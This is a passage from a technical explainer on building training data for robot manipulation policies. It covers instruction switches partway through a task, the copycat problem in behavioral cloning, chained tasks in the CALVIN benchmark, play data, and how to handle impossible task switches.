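Successful recordings of the same switch can differ in their value as training data. In a controlled *DeRail* experiment, two training sets covered the same 223 switches from the same states, and every recording ended in success. One set came from π0.5 alone. For the other, *DeRail* also ran π0.5 with the instructions of competing tasks whose demonstrations passed near the arm, and exaggerated the difference between its movements for those tasks and for the requested one. The recordings made with this guidance were 13% shorter on average. Policies trained on them completed 41.9% of switches when tested without the guidance, compared with 34.2% for policies trained on the other set. More direct changes of course seem to make better training examples.

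Some contrasting data may have little effect. The researchers also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short recordings in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm didn't move. When they gave this instruction partway through a task, the gripper moved 7.9 cm on average over the next 20 steps. After 100 steps, it was at least 10 cm from where it had been when they gave the instruction, in all 50 runs. The recordings started from poses spread across the workspace, so perhaps too few showed a gripper about to close on an object.

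### Copying past actions

A policy that receives several past images has another clue to the task, because the images show how the arm has been moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied this problem in agents without a goal input. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every action in the recording correctly except the driver's switch from brake to throttle, but a car controlled by that policy would never start moving.

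They argue that this happens when an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover the last action from its observations. To test for it, they trained imitators on pairs of consecutive observations in six simulated control tasks, and trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks. For a humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.693 for the expert. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

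The same shortcut limits how much a few goal changes can help. If a 200-step recording contains one switch, a policy that continues its recent motion is wrong only around the switch, because its motion fits the old goal until then and the new one soon afterwards. A builder can counter this by sampling the steps just after a switch more often during training.

Giving the policy only the current image removes the history but leaves the clue in the arm's position. It can also remove information the policy needs, such as the speed of a moving object. Wen and colleagues instead use the same kind of training as task scrubbing, except that the added network predicts the previous action rather than the task. That network also receives the correct current action, so the features lose only the information about the past that doesn't help predict the current action. The method improved performance across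 a variety of tasks.

### Chained tasks and play

A goal can also change after the robot has finished a task. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated benchmark that tests this with 1,000 chains of five instructions, such as opening a drawer and then pushing a block into it. The robot returns to a neutral pose before each new chain, which breaks the correlation between its starting pose and the first task. Within a chain, each later task starts wherever the previous one ended.

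Their original baseline, which is far weaker than current policies, completed the first task in 48.9% of chains but the second in only 12.9%. Its performance depended strongly on the robot's initial position. Some of the later tasks may also have been harder, but Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in recent VLAs. After one LIBERO-Goal task was complete, π0.5 succeeded at the next in 25.1% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 2.2%.

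It is better to begin some recordings where a different task ended and draw the next task at random from those that are possible. If the robot always closed the drawer after using the stove, the arm's position at the stove would reveal the next goal. Returning to a neutral pose before every recording would also prevent this, but the dataset would then contain no examples of starting elsewhere.

Unsegmented play data contains many such transitions without anyone planning them. Mees and colleagues recorded about 24 hours of it from three people, whose only guideline was to explore without dropping objects off the table. A window that starts as the hand leaves a drawer and ends at a block shows how to get from one activity to the next. Changes of mind halfway through a reach are probably less common, and tasks that depend on another task come up less often, so a builder may need to record both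 deliberately.

### Too many pairs and impossible switches

With n tasks there are n(n − 1) possible switches, so ten tasks have 90 and a hundred have 9,900, and each switch can happen at many different moments. A builder may not need to cover them all. *ReSteer* generated data for only 20 of the 90 switches, and success rose by 3.9 percentage points on those and 3.7 on the other 70. The gains are small, but they suggest that training on some switches can help a policy with others.

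Some switches are impossible or unsafe. For example, a robot carrying a glass shouldn't open its gripper when asked for a spoon. The first task can also interfere with the second. Wang and colleagues excluded five of the 90 LIBERO-Goal task pairs because completing one task moved something the other needed. Mees and colleagues removed chains of tasks in which the robot would have to put something in a drawer it had just closed.

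ReSteer's stage labels assume that every task involves picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. The generated movements depend on this assumption, but the estimate of mutual information doesn't. If the robot is holding a bowl and the new task needs a bottle, the matching "transport" state has a bottle in the gripper, and a straight-line movement can't swap the bowl for the bottle. Stage matching therefore suits switches that keep the same object, such as taking the bowl to the sink instead of the shelf. If the new task needs a different object, the recording must first show the robot putting down what it holds. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the robot was already holding something by step 60 in about 60% of trials, so a dataset without such recordings would miss many of the switches people might ask for.
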